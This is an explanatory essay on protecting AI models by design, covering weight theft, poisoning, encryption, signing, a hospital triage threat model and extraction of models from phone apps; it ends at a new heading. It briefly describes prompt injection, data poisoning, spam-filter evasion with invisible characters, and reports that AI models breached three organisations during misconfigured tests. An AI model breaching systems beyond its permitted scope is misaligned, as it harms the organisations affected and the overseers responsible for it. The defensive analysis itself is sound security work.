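# Cybersecurity by design for AI systems: how far to protect models and algorithms

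## What is being protected, and from whom?

An AI system is software, so an attacker can steal it, tamper with it or put it out of service. Security by design means making protection against these attacks a requirement from the first design decision until the system is retired, instead of adding defences once it is running. One proposal within this approach is that developers should keep a model's algorithms secret by protecting and encrypting them, with stronger protection for more critical applications. A model that balances load on a power grid would get stronger protection than one that recommends films.

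Existing guidance supports spending more on the security of important AI systems. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) is a risk analysis from France's national cybersecurity agency. Agencies from eighteen other countries co-signed the English version. It calls for AI systems to be secure from the design stage, and for organisations to weigh the sensitivity of the intended use before they deploy anything. Microsoft's guidance on assessing AI risk suggests rating a compromise as critical when the model serves a business-critical application. The claim that an important model should also be secret needs a further argument, and whether that argument works depends on what people mean by "the algorithm" and what an attacker would want to do with it.

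### Four meanings of "the algorithm"

Sometimes "algorithm" means the source code that engineers write to prepare data, train a model and serve its answers to users. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines. Someone who steals code like this gets a worked-out method and can look for bugs in the owner's systems. They don't get a trained model, and would need their own data, hardware and engineers to make one.

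The architecture is the structure of a model before training begins: how many layers it has, how they connect, and what each one computes. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this is little enough information for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building, and that many staff need to know it to do their jobs. A thief who has only the architecture must still pay to train the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023.

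Training produces the model weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, described them in an interview for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them, which hold everything the model has learned from its data. Someone who steals the weights has the finished product and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things to use it. The first is computing power, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The second is the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. After that, nobody can monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model.

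Developers also have know-how to protect, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call *algorithmic insight*. They define it as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, in whatever form people hold it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model more usable. They argue that this makes some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They add that a stolen training recipe is worth little to anyone without the hardware, data and talent to carry it out, unless they can sell it to somebody who has them.

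These meanings overlap. Architectural designs count as insights under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition, and stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so a thief can get it by breaking into a server or by getting one of those people to talk. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide to securing AI systems across their lifecycle, uses "algorithms" more broadly, for the logic, components and methods that shape a system's behaviour, and lists encryption among the protections.

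Of these things, encryption suits weights best, because they sit in very large files (terabytes for frontier models, the most capable of their time) that most people who work with a model never need to read in full. Code is harder to encrypt because engineers have to read and edit it every day. Some ideas can be explained in a few sentences, and encryption does almost nothing to protect those once researchers start discussing them.

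### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually aim to protect three properties of an asset, and a model can lose any one of them without losing the others. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the asset without authorization, integrity means that nobody alters it without authorization, and availability means that nobody can disable it without authorization.

Unauthorized copying of a model is a failure of confidentiality. RAND counted one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The owner's copy still works after a theft, and SecurityWeek notes that a skilled intruder can take the weights without changing the original file, so the owner may never find out.

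Integrity fails when an attacker poisons a model by altering its training data or weights so that it gives wrong answers. The attacker may never read the weights. ANSSI describes an attacker who corrupts a training database so that the errors surface only once the model is in service. The agency says this takes real effort because developers already use practices that make models more resilient to bad data. It still considers the attack especially dangerous where a model sorts images for health care or physical security.

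An attacker can make a system unavailable without learning anything or changing the model's answers. If a hospital relies on a model to prioritise scans, the scans pile up when an attacker wipes the servers or floods them with requests until they stop responding. ANSSI worries about a slower version of this problem, in which an organisation may no longer have people able to take over from a failed system after years of heavy automation. It considers this risk greatest in critical settings such as industrial plants.

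Measures that protect one property can harm another. If a company encrypts its only copy of a model and then loses the key, the model stays confidential but is no longer available. RAND's strictest security level explicitly makes this kind of trade by barring staff from connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production.

### Keys, and the three states of data

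Encryption scrambles data with a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the right key can reverse the scrambling, but to everyone else the file looks like noise. With a good modern method, they cannot feasibly recover the contents by trying keys one after another. The key still has to be guarded, but it is much smaller than the file and so easier to protect.

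How well encryption works depends on what is happening to the data. It is a mature technique both for data at rest, such as on a disk or backup tape, and for data in transit between machines. For weights at rest, the guidance document *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encryption, with the keys kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys apart from the data they unlock. For data in transit, it recommends the latest version of Transport Layer Security, the protocol that also protects ordinary web traffic.

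Data is harder to protect while it is in use. An ordinary processor cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so to run a model the computer has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where an intruder with enough control of the machine can read them. If a service answers customers all day, its weights stay decrypted all day. The main remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts and processes data only inside a protected area of the chip. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but according to the report the technology was not yet ready for production.

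### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a model?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, argued that a cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it, a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The principle is practical because many people build and service a system, so its design tends to leak, and replacing the design takes years, while replacing a key takes minutes. Engineers use the phrase "security by obscurity", usually as an insult, for defences that work only while attackers don't know about them.

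Encrypting a model or its algorithms is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs was writing about the cipher, and he did not mean that armies should publish their messages. When a company encrypts its weights, the weights are the message, so the company can keep them private while using a published encryption method, announcing which one, and keeping only the key secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle constrains the defences around the weights. At its third security level, RAND assumes that an attacker may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers", which is close to Kerckhoffs's assumption. At the fourth level, RAND also has organisations designate details of their weight security as sensitive. This is consistent with the principle as long as the defences would hold without that secrecy.

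A harder case is a model that is itself a security measure. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A criminal who steals the weights can study how the detection works and learn to evade it, and the same applies to spam and phishing filters. If such a detector works only while criminals cannot see inside it, its weights serve as a secret key, but a poor one, because the bank cannot change them in minutes and each payment the model blocks or passes reveals a little about how it works. Secrecy seems to be the bank's best option, since criminals will adapt to any rule they can read, but the bank ought to have other checks in place for when the weights leak.

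### Attackers by resources

How much protection an AI system needs depends on who might attack it. A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and how they could attack. To classify the threats, RAND sorts attacks into five *operational capacities* by the resources behind them, and pairs each with a security level meant to stop it.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
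|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
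| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The categories describe operations, so a well-funded state can also run a low-budget one. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. RAND puts a disgruntled senior researcher in the same category as criminal gangs because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures differ.

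These thresholds are rough points on a continuum, based on expert judgement. The experts agreed much more closely about what the weaker attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret. Automation also makes headcount a less reliable measure of an attacker's capability. ANSSI reported in 2025 that AI was already reducing the expertise needed for phishing, searching for software flaws and writing malicious code, so one person today may be able to run an operation listed in the table as needing several.

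Attackers with few resources can also be dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists who rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

### Criticality is not capability

Both studies deal with theft and explicitly leave integrity and availability almost entirely aside. The proposal to scale secrecy with criticality starts instead from the harm that follows if a system fails or is compromised. Application criticality depends on how a model is used, so the same model can be critical in one application and trivial in another. Capability is what the model can do for whoever runs it, and anyone who obtains the weights obtains it too. One reason RAND gives for calling a model's weights "critical to secure" is that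 the model's capabilities could endanger the public, which is a judgement about the model, however its owner uses it.

A factory might use a small model to adjust a chemical production line. This use is critical because a wrong setting could injure people. An attacker who altered the model's weights could cause such injuries or disrupt production, but a thief who copied them would gain little beyond the ability to run a similar line. If the factory used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, nobody would need to steal it, but tampering would be just as dangerous. Another company might use a frontier model only to draft advertisements. A failure would delay some advertisements, but a thief would gain all of the model's abilities, including any that the company never used. A rule that based secrecy requirements on how critical a model's use is would guard the factory's model closely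 against copying and leave the frontier model lightly protected.

The fraud detector shows that a critical system sometimes also needs secrecy, because reading the model helps a criminal defeat it. ANSSI's checklist for organisations has separate questions on whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation and whether its models need confidentiality at all. A bank with a fraud detector could well answer yes to both. The factory should answer yes on malfunction and, in most cases, no on confidentiality.

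## What does building security in from the start involve?

The bank and the factory would each have to decide what their model needs protection from before they build or buy it, because the answer affects choices that are expensive to change later. Suppose a hospital wants a triage model, which rates how urgently each emergency patient needs care. If the hospital signs up for a supplier's remote service and then finds that it cannot tolerate a network failure, it needs new hardware, a new contract and another round of clinical testing, whereas noticing the problem at the design stage would only mean changing the design.

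### From joint guidelines to a European standard

Much of today's guidance on building security into AI systems from the start goes back to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023 with agencies from sixteen other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They place most of the responsibility on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Users usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the provider should build in the protections, make the safest setting the default, and tell users about any remaining risk.

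Assigning responsibility to a single provider works poorly when a hospital buys a model from one company and retrains it on its own records. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides responsibility among developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who run it within their own infrastructure, and data custodians, who control the data it depends on. One organisation can hold several roles, and this hospital would hold all three. The Code has thirteen principles, most of them marked with the roles primarily responsible, and it adds the end of a system's life as a fifth phase.

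The government took the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, to turn it into an international standard. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, looked at first glance the same as the Code. In December 2025 it adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the thirteen principles, the five phases and the division of roles. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard, so it is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires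 it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the UK would soon update its Code to match, but in May the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page still showed no changes since publication.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is closer to a catalogue of safeguards, arranged by lifecycle stage and by the threats they address. It leaves each organisation to decide who implements them.

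The European standard requires some protections in all cases and others only under certain conditions. Developers must give recipients a way to verify that a model is authentic, and developers and operators must maintain and test a recovery plan. They must keep weights secret only where the weights "could be confidential", and then with "proportionate protections", so a system can be critical without having to be secret.

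### Design: the triage model's assets and boundaries

The hospital starts its threat model by listing what an attacker could harm. The list includes patient records, the model weights, the data on past admissions used to train the model, settings such as the score at which a patient counts as urgent, the logs, and the service, which has to work at all hours.

Next, the hospital marks the trust boundaries, the points where one part of the system should check data or commands from another before accepting them.

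| Boundary | What crosses it | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ward to model | Vital signs and nurses' entries | The values are plausible and come from a known device or member of staff |
| Records system to model | Medical history | The request covers one patient and only the fields the model uses |
| Supplier to hospital | New versions of the model and its software | The files are genuine and the hospital has approved them |
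| Training system to live system | Retrained weights | The data has a known source and the weights have passed testing |
| Model to patient queue | Urgency scores | The score is within range and a nurse can overrule it |

A tampered update ranks first for likely harm to patients. An attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could send out a version that underrates chest pain. The scores would still look ordinary, so many patients could wait too long before anyone noticed. An outage ranks second because, although it is probably more likely than tampering, staff would notice it at once and could go back to sorting patients by hand. Theft of patient records through the triage server ranks third because it is serious but does not change who gets treated first. This ranking is a judgement, and a hospital with few experienced triage nurses might put an outage first.

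The hospital changes the architecture to guard against each attack. To guard against a tampered update, for example, it stops the supplier from installing anything on the live system. New versions go to a separate test server, where staff check the supplier's digital signature and run the model on past cases for which doctors have already agreed on the correct ratings. A clinician and a security officer must then both approve the change, and the hospital keeps the old version in case the new one doesn't work properly.

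The hospital runs the model on its own servers so that triage continues if the internet connection fails. It also chooses queue software that works without any scores. NCSC and CISA similarly advise having an alternative ready for mission-critical systems.

To protect patient records, the hospital gives the model very little access. A small gateway program passes it a dozen fields about one patient at a time. The model has no password for the records database and can write only a score. Its server cannot open connections to the internet. An intruder who took over the server could see data about the patients now in the queue, but could not download the records of everyone the hospital has treated.

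Copying the model is not among the top three attacks, and the protection against outages makes copying easier because the weights now sit in the hospital's server room, where the supplier cannot guard them. A rule that made critical models more secret would push the hospital towards a remote service, which stops working when the network fails. The hospital still has one good reason to guard the weights. NCSC and CISA warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct some of a model's training data, which in this case is medical records.

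A design choice can sometimes remove an attack altogether. A large language model could read nurses' notes and referral letters, but it would expose the hospital to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. A smaller model that takes only vital signs and coded symptoms avoids this attack because it doesn't process free text. It might also miss important information in the notes, so the hospital has to test how much accuracy it would lose. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system does not need. The hospital should choose the kind of model early, because changing it later would require new training data and new clinical tests.

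### Development: what goes into the weights

Training is hard to undo. If the hospital discovers that someone corrupted part of its training data, it cannot simply delete those records from the model's weights and will usually have to train the model again. ETSI warns that developers are likely to find poisoned data only after training, if they find it at all.

The main defence is to keep good records. ETSI requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where they got it and how the model uses it. The hospital can do the same with its own data by recording which department supplied each batch of admissions, when, and who assigned the urgency ratings. It can also compute a hash of the finished dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hospital later learns that someone falsified one clinic's records, it can work out which versions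 of the model used them.

NCSC and CISA recommend hashing or signing the model as well, as soon as training ends. This lets the hospital detect later changes to the file, but a model trained on poisoned data would still have a valid hash. The past cases on the test server might catch such a model, but they might miss it if the attacker targeted a rare combination of symptoms that none of the cases includes.

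If the hospital starts from somebody else's model, it should scan the file and open it first in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable inside. NCSC and CISA advise treating third-party model files as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run programs on the machine.

ETSI also requires developers to train and tune models in a dedicated environment, and to keep training data there unless it is public. The hospital's live triage server therefore never holds the past admissions, so a break-in there does not expose years of old records. An engineer experimenting with the model also cannot change the version that nurses are using.

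### Deployment: testing the isolation

Once the system is deployed, anyone who can send it queries can try to reconstruct the model from its answers or look for inputs that produce wrong ones. ETSI requires developers who give outside customers access to a model to apply controls against such attacks, such as a limit on how fast anyone can query it. The hospital can be stricter because it has few legitimate users. It can allow only the queue software to contact the model and have the server alert staff to any unusual burst of requests.

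A hospital that rents computing power for training also depends on the owner of the hardware. ETSI published a specification for such platforms in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification covers secure boot, which helps confirm that nobody has altered the system's components, and isolation between customers who share AI chips. It also covers recovering training after a failure or an attack.

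The triage design assumes that the server has no route to the internet. Someone has to check this on the installed machine, because a configuration error can break the isolation and would not appear in a diagram. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

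The hospital's testers should try to contact an outside address from the triage server, read the record of a patient who is not in the queue, and install an unsigned model. The hospital should connect the system to real patients only after all three attempts fail, and the testers should repeat them whenever someone changes the network. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment and recommends independent testers, who are less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

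Some decisions at this stage are nearly impossible to reverse. A supplier that has handed over the weights cannot be sure of getting every copy back. Once nurses rely on the scores, switching the model off disrupts care, even when there is a good reason to do it. The hospital should therefore agree in its contract, before the model is used with the first patient, how the supplier will help during an attack and how quickly.

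### Operation: updates, logs and retirement

Updates and retraining can change a model after it has passed its tests. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. When it released a separate specification on continuous checking, ETSI (2026) argued that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change in these ways.

The hospital's approval process seems to conflict with the advice of NCSC and CISA that every product should update automatically by default. Holding back every security fix for clinical review would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for weeks. The two agencies also recommend modular updates, which would let the hospital install operating system fixes quickly, after a basic check that triage still runs, and keep the full approval process for changes to the model.

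Attackers can also work slowly. If the hospital retrains its model on nurses' corrections, someone with a staff login could enter false corrections over several months, and they would be hard to separate from the genuine ones afterwards. Dated copies of the training data would let the hospital restore a version from before the attack. ETSI requires operators to keep logs of what users and the system do, and recommends analysing them for unexpected behaviour. The hospital could track how often nurses overrule the model. A sudden rise could mean an attack, a new illness in the area or a faulty thermometer, so the hospital should investigate before deciding whether to switch the model off.

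The hospital has to set up this logging before the system goes live, because nobody can reconstruct logs the system never kept. The logs will contain patient details, so they need protection too.

The defence against an outage also needs upkeep. Nurses can fall back on sorting patients by hand only if they still know how, and ANSSI has raised the concern that skills fade after years of automation. Regular shifts without the model would keep nurses in practice and show whether the queue software works without scores.

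When the hospital retires the model, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Copies will exist on the live server, the test server and in backups. The list of assets from the design stage helps the hospital find them, provided somebody has kept it up to date.

### Does early security work pay off?

NCSC and CISA claim that investing in security by design "will prevent costly redesigns later", but they give no figures. The ETSI standard contains no data on incidents or costs either. In a UK government consultation, 80% of the 116 people and organisations who answered the question about the government's plan for a code and a standard agreed with the plan. Their support is not evidence that systems built this way suffer fewer attacks.

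RAND's guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is based on expert judgement. To rank its controls, RAND took threats from lists by two security groups, OWASP and BIML, and scored each control by a weighted sum of the threats it addresses. It did not use records of real attacks, and it offers the ranking only as a starting point. In the design chapter, the first control for algorithms is regular penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, followed by encryption combined with access controls. Some of the matches between threats and controls look doubtful. For example, RAND lists confidential computing as a defence against model inversion, in which an attacker infers training data from a model. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected area of the chip, which would stop an intruder from reading the weights to infer the data, but would not stop a user who infers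 it from the model's answers alone.

Without better data, the case for doing security work early is strongest for decisions that are obviously expensive to change, such as where the triage model runs. It is much weaker for the security newsletters ETSI also suggests, because a hospital could start one at any time.

Security by design does slow development, and NCSC and CISA acknowledge that it "requires significant resources throughout a system's life cycle". If the triage model works, each month of delay also deprives patients of its benefits. A sensible compromise is to spend the early effort on decisions that are hard to reverse, and to adjust settings such as query limits and alert thresholds once the system is running. ETSI leaves room for this by letting operators consider cost when they choose controls. The compromise helps less with the most capable models, whose developers may have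 to plan secure facilities years ahead.

Another common complaint is that the guidance is too vague to follow. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 45% of the 107 respondents to a question about the draft Code thought it had enough detail, 32% thought it did not, and the rest did not know. The government described the 45% as a majority, although it is less than half. Even among the satisfied respondents who left comments, the most frequent request was for more detail. The government declined to add sub-provisions, partly because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos.

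The government has a point, because the same Code has to work for a small shop's chatbot and for a company that builds large language models. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers both cases. It interprets "regularly" as anything from continuous to weekly for high-risk situations, and as quarterly or yearly for low-risk ones. This is a sensible use of criticality, since it determines how often an organisation checks a system without assuming the system must be secret. The guide's hospital example is a chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments, so a triage team would still need its own analysis.

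Vagueness is a bigger problem when a supplier claims to comply, because two auditors could easily disagree about whether its protections are "proportionate". Sotiropoulos deliberately leaves out how to verify conformity. ETSI is covering that in a separate specification, TS 104 216, which techUK described in January 2026 as still in development. A hospital choosing a supplier would learn more from the supplier's threat model and latest penetration test than from its claim to follow the standard.

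## How are stored models encrypted and signed?

Suppose the supplier of the triage model wants to send the hospital a newly trained version. The file will sit on the training cluster's disks, in a backup, in a cloud storage account and on the hospital's test server, and somebody could copy or alter it in any of these places. Transport Layer Security protects the file only while it moves between them, as Sharif points out in an Internet-Draft, a working proposal to the body that writes internet standards. The supplier therefore has to encrypt the file itself.

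### A key for the file and a key for the key

The supplier could keep one key in a secure key service and have the service encrypt everything. However, these services handle small pieces of data. Google Cloud's accepts at most 64 kibibytes at a time, and a terabyte of weights is about 15 million times that. The usual solution is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure, which for the triage model would go like this:

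1. The training cluster generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The key service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the service.
3. The cluster stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped copy.
4. To open the file, a server sends the wrapped key to the key service. If the server has permission, the service unwraps the key and returns it.
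5. The server decrypts the weights with the data key.

The wrapped key is safe to store beside the weights because it is useless without the key service. Each version of the model can have its own data key, and one master key can wrap them all. To replace the master key, the supplier only has to rewrap the short data keys, not re-encrypt terabytes of weights. A thief who already has both the encrypted file and its data key can still decrypt the file after the master key is replaced.

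AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that encrypting data leaves its owner with a key to protect. An attacker will then look for a person or program with permission to use that key. Suppose the supplier lets six engineers, the program that runs the model and a nightly backup script unwrap data keys. An intruder who steals the script's password can use the key service to unwrap a data key, and the log will show a permitted action. The script never needed this permission, because it can back up the file in encrypted form. RAND therefore pairs encryption with role-based access limits, and advises keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

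The hospital needs a key service in its own building, because its live server has no internet connection and could not reach the supplier when it restarts. The supplier therefore has to trust the hospital's staff with access to the weights. It would prefer to run the key service itself, so that it could cut off a customer whose server had been breached.

### Secrecy and proof of origin

Encryption hides a file's contents, but it does not always reveal that someone has changed them. With some methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an attacker can damage weights without reading them. Authenticated encryption prevents this by computing a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. If the data changes, the tag no longer matches and the program rejects the file. Google Cloud recommends AES-GCM, which is an authenticated method. RAND's catalogue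 recommends encrypting weights "to ensure confidentiality and integrity", but encryption ensures integrity only if it is authenticated.

The hospital can't tell who made the file even if the tag matches, because anyone with the data key can compute a valid tag. If the hospital and the supplier both have the key, a dishonest hospital employee could alter the model, encrypt it again and pass it off as the supplier's.

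A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The supplier computes a hash of the model and signs the hash with a private key that it shares with nobody. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Free software for this has existed since April 2025, when *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for models of any format and size. The tool's sponsor, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it.

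The hospital also has to know whose signature to expect, since a criminal can sign a file too. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* check a model's signature against a particular identity and the login provider that vouches for it.

This check confirms only that the file is the one the supplier signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this when it claims the check confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". Like a hash, a signature can be valid on a poisoned model, and Sharif adds that signatures on model files do not cover the model's answers. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to go beyond signing the file by keeping tamper-proof records of a model's metadata. Such records could help a hospital trace a bad model to its source, provided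 the entries were true when they were signed.

A model can be signed without being encrypted, and vice versa. Anyone can read a signed open-weight model, while an encrypted file from a criminal may be secret and still dangerous to run. If the hospital could insist on only one protection for the triage model, it should choose the signature, because the signature protects the patients while encryption mainly protects the supplier's investment.

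### CryptoTensors: encrypting a model piece by piece

Programs that run language models often read an index at the start of the file and then load only the parts they need. Encrypting the whole file hides the index too, so the program has to decrypt everything first. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a file format that avoids this. It extends Safetensors, a popular format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which was designed to replace an older format whose files could run an attacker's code when opened.

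A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, or block of weights. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable but signs it, and encrypts each tensor with a separate data key. The header also holds the wrapped data keys, the authentication tags and the owner's rules about who may open the file. Before a server can use the model, its loading software verifies the signature, checks any rules about the server itself, and obtains the master key. If a remote key service holds that key, the service makes its own checks before releasing it. Common programs for running models, such as Transformers and vLLM, can use the format once the CryptoTensors library replaces the Safetensors library.

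Encryption made models much slower to load. A model with 32 billion parameters took 108 seconds to load in Transformers instead of 21, and 112 seconds in vLLM instead of 8. Across six model sizes, loading took roughly 2 to 6 times as long in Transformers and 6 to 20 times as long in vLLM. Zhu and colleagues say loading in vLLM took about 8 times as long on average, which is lower than their measurements imply. Once loaded, the encrypted models ran at almost the same speed as unencrypted ones.

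These ratios probably overstate the delay on a freshly started server. One unencrypted model of about 15 gigabytes loaded in under two seconds, far faster than the test machine's hard disk could have read it, so the file was presumably already in memory. With a slow disk, much of the loading time would go to reading the disk, whether or not the model was encrypted. Better code should also reduce the delay. In a timed load of a single large tensor, decryption took only 14% of the time, and copying and converting data took most of the rest.

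The security limits are harder to fix. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the file but no keys and that the key service is trustworthy. They leave key distribution out of scope. The format does not protect decrypted weights in memory. Google Cloud's procedure keeps the master key inside the key service, but CryptoTensors sends it to the server that loads the model. An intruder on that server could use it to decrypt any other model that the owner had protected with the same key.

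CryptoTensors also lets an owner encrypt only some of the tensors. For one model, encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save it. But the signature covers only the header, which holds no authentication tags for unencrypted tensors, so nothing in the format as Zhu and colleagues describe it would reveal a change to them. An owner who encrypts only the tensors that must stay secret could therefore leave most of the model open to tampering.

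### When the attacker owns the phone

A company that puts a model in a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs the app, including competitors and criminals. The app must be able to decrypt the model, and the phone's owner can inspect the app while it runs. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on such models, explains that attackers can rely on a readable copy reaching memory, however many times the developer encrypted the model.

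*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well apps protected their models. It examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. Among the machine learning apps, 26% of those from Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% of those from one of the Chinese stores.

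The researchers then picked 82 apps that seemed to use encryption and tried to recover their models. Many of the apps required something the researchers lacked, such as a local bank account, so they got the model to run in only 29. They recovered readable models from 18 of those, which is 62%, although the paper reports 66%. One lending app had encrypted its models twice, but the researchers still recovered them. They used deliberately simple methods, so a skilled attacker would probably have done better. But they chose most of the apps for popularity and variety, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general.

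The 18 recovered models affected 347 apps because many apps buy their models from the same few suppliers. Some of the models checked whether a phone's camera was looking at a live person or a photograph, a test lenders use to verify customers. These models need to be kept secret for the same reason as the bank's fraud detector. Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among the apps that relied on remote models. Developers seem to have put the models that most needed secrecy on phones, where secrecy is hardest to keep, because checking live video requires a fast response.

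Sun and colleagues contacted twelve companies and heard back from five. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for better hardware.

Later work suggests the problem has persisted. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the tool DeMistify automatically extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) concludes that encryption and code obfuscation are not enough to stop such automated reuse. Phones now run small language models too, and *FlexServe* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises the core of a phone's operating system can steal the weights of these models while they are running.

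*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files it examined from Apple's own operating systems. It covers a different group of models from the earlier counts, so it does not show whether apps have improved. Many of Apple's models do small jobs such as ranking suggestions, and a thief would gain little from copying one.

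To detect tampering, Apple devices verify a seal over the whole system volume when they start, but Agyemang and colleagues found no check on individual model files after that. On a test device whose restrictions they had removed, changing 16 bytes of one model flipped 7 of its 8 test predictions. An ordinary app could not have made this change. The researchers say that checking a hash whenever a model loads would have caught all their edits with little overhead, though an attacker with full control of the device might disable that check too.

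A spammer with a copy of Apple's text message filters can test messages in private, which may be a reason to keep the filters secret. When researchers added invisible characters to 20 messages, one filter changed its answer on 13. They suggest removing such characters before the filter reads a message. They have not tested this, but it is a better idea than hiding the model, because it could work even against a spammer who already has a copy.

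### Which attackers does storage encryption stop?

| Attacker | What happens if the stored file is encrypted | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk or backup | The thief cannot read the weights, unless the keys are on the same disk | A separate key service |
| Storage administrator without access to keys | The administrator can copy or delete the file but not read it | Backups under someone else's control |
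| Employee or program with access to keys | Encryption does not stop them | Fewer permissions and alerts for unusual requests |
| Intruder on the server running the model | The intruder can read the weights in memory | Hardware that protects data in use |
| Owner of a phone with the model on it | The owner can often recover the weights | Running the model on a server instead |
| Impostor posing as the supplier | The impostor can encrypt a harmful model too | A signature from an identity the customer already trusts |
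| Customer who only sends queries | Encryption has no effect, because the customer never touches the file | Limits on queries |

Envelope encryption also gives saboteurs a new target, the master key. If an attacker deleted it, every copy of the triage model that depends on it, including the backups, would become unreadable at the next restart. The hospital should therefore require a waiting period before anyone can delete a master key, and keep a spare copy offline.

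## Can a model stay protected while it is running?

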